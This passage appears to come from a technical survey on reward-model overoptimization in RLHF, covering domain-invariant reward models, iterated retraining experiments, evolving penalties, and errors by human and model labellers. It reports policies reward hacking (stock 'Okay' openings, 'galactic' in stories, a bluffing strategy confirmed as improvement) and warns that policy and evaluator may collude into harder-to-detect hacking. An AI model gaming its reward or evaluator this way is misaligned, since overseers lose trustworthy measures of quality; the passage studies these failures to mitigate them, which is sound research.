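*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses unlabelled examples of the new kind of text instead. It trains the reward model so that its internal features look alike for old and new texts, and bounds the model's error on the new texts by its error on the old ones plus a multiple of the distance between the two distributions. Such a bound can hold only if the true ranking also changes gradually as the text changes. Changing one digit in a drug dose, for example, barely changes a text but can make the better answer the worse one.

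In their results, a reward model trained on short fragments of arguments had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the scores of long essays. Adapting it with unlabelled essays raised the correlation to 0.56, but training on labelled essays raised it to 0.86. In translating preferences from English to other languages, however, the method often did as well as training on labels in the new language.

### Retraining on new comparisons

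The more common remedy is to collect comparisons of the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of this procedure in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. A new reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters learned from these labels, and PPO trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it.

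Overoptimization became less severe from round to round. In the first round, the gold reward fell below its starting level once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the initial policy. By the fourth round, the gold reward stayed above that level even at large distances for the methods that restarted from the initial policy. But the gains mostly levelled off after three rounds, and every variant still showed some overoptimization after four.

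Training the reward model on all the comparisons from every round worked best. This uses more data each round, so it does not show whether recent comparisons are better than old ones. Two other variants kept the amount of data constant, one by using only the latest comparisons and the other by sampling from all rounds. Both did much better than the first round, which suggests that the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number.

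The most robust way to start each round was to discard the trained policy and return to the initial policy with the better reward model. When training continued from the latest policy, an overoptimized policy usually failed to recover, and its average gold reward did not exceed zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to the loss of variety in the policy's responses, which can leave the new reward model few good answers to reward.

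Restarting gives up monotonic improvement, because the return drops back to its initial level at the start of each round. The policies at the ends of the rounds may improve steadily, but no theorem guarantees it. A developer who wanted such a guarantee could use the fresh-label test to compare the final policies of two rounds. At an accuracy of 0.05, the test would need about four times as many labelled pairs as a round of training used in this experiment.

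With four rounds, the reward model also stays fixed for long stretches. *CoRe* (2026) shortens these stretches for video generators by continually refitting the reward model on the generator's current samples. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward model fixed and adds penalties to its score. Every five updates, a language model reads 32 recent responses, looks for suspicious patterns in the highly rated ones, and may write a new penalty. A second model then applies the current penalties to every response.

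Baldo and colleagues tested this on counselling replies and short stories, using outside benchmarks to estimate true quality. Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising, while the counselling benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 and the writing benchmark from 58.9 to 54.8. About 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained "galactic". With penalties, the benchmarks peaked at 3.92 and 62.1 and ended at 3.80 and 60.5. The method needs no new human labels, but it responds only to habits that the first model detects. They also retrained the reward model on the habits they had found, but this alone did not prevent reward hacking.

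### When the labellers are wrong too

New labels help only to the extent that labellers can judge the policy's new behaviour. Labellers, like reward models, may be reliable mainly on the kinds of response they have seen before. A policy that has moved far from $\pi_0$ may write longer arguments, use unfamiliar methods or make errors that take an expert to find.

As with the learned reward, the fresh-label test measures the true policy advantage plus the policy advantage of an error $e_L$, which is the labellers' score minus the true reward. If no score is wrong by more than $\eta$, a candidate for a single-response task is certain to be better only when its measured advantage exceeds $\Delta + 2\eta$. More labels reduce $\Delta$ but not $\eta$. If the labellers also score the bluff at 0.9, a test with 4,239 pairs will confirm always bluffing as an improvement of about 0.38.

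Some evidence suggests that this is a practical problem. Wu and Choudhury note that more complex tasks demand more expertise and time from the people who supervise them. Baldo and colleagues cite a finding that psychiatrists agree poorly when they rate language model responses, even with a shared and calibrated scoring guide. This disagreement means that at least some of the individual scores are far from the true reward, but it differs from a shared bias in that averaging over many raters would reduce it.

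The difficulty remains when a model replaces people as the judge. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a result in which one model repeatedly judged another's output, and the score kept rising while the true quality fell. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other may settle on reward hacking that is harder to detect.

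We cannot tell from the retraining experiments how serious the problem is. Wolf and colleagues used the same gold model to label the comparisons and to measure the result, so their labeller was right by definition, however far the policy moved. Ackermann and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-4.1 nano in place of the gold model, and the win rate rose from 57% to 70%. But again the same model both labelled the comparisons and judged the result.

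To detect the labellers' own mistakes, a developer needs judges who know something the labellers did not. For example, a second camera angle would have shown that the robotic hand only appeared to reach for the object.
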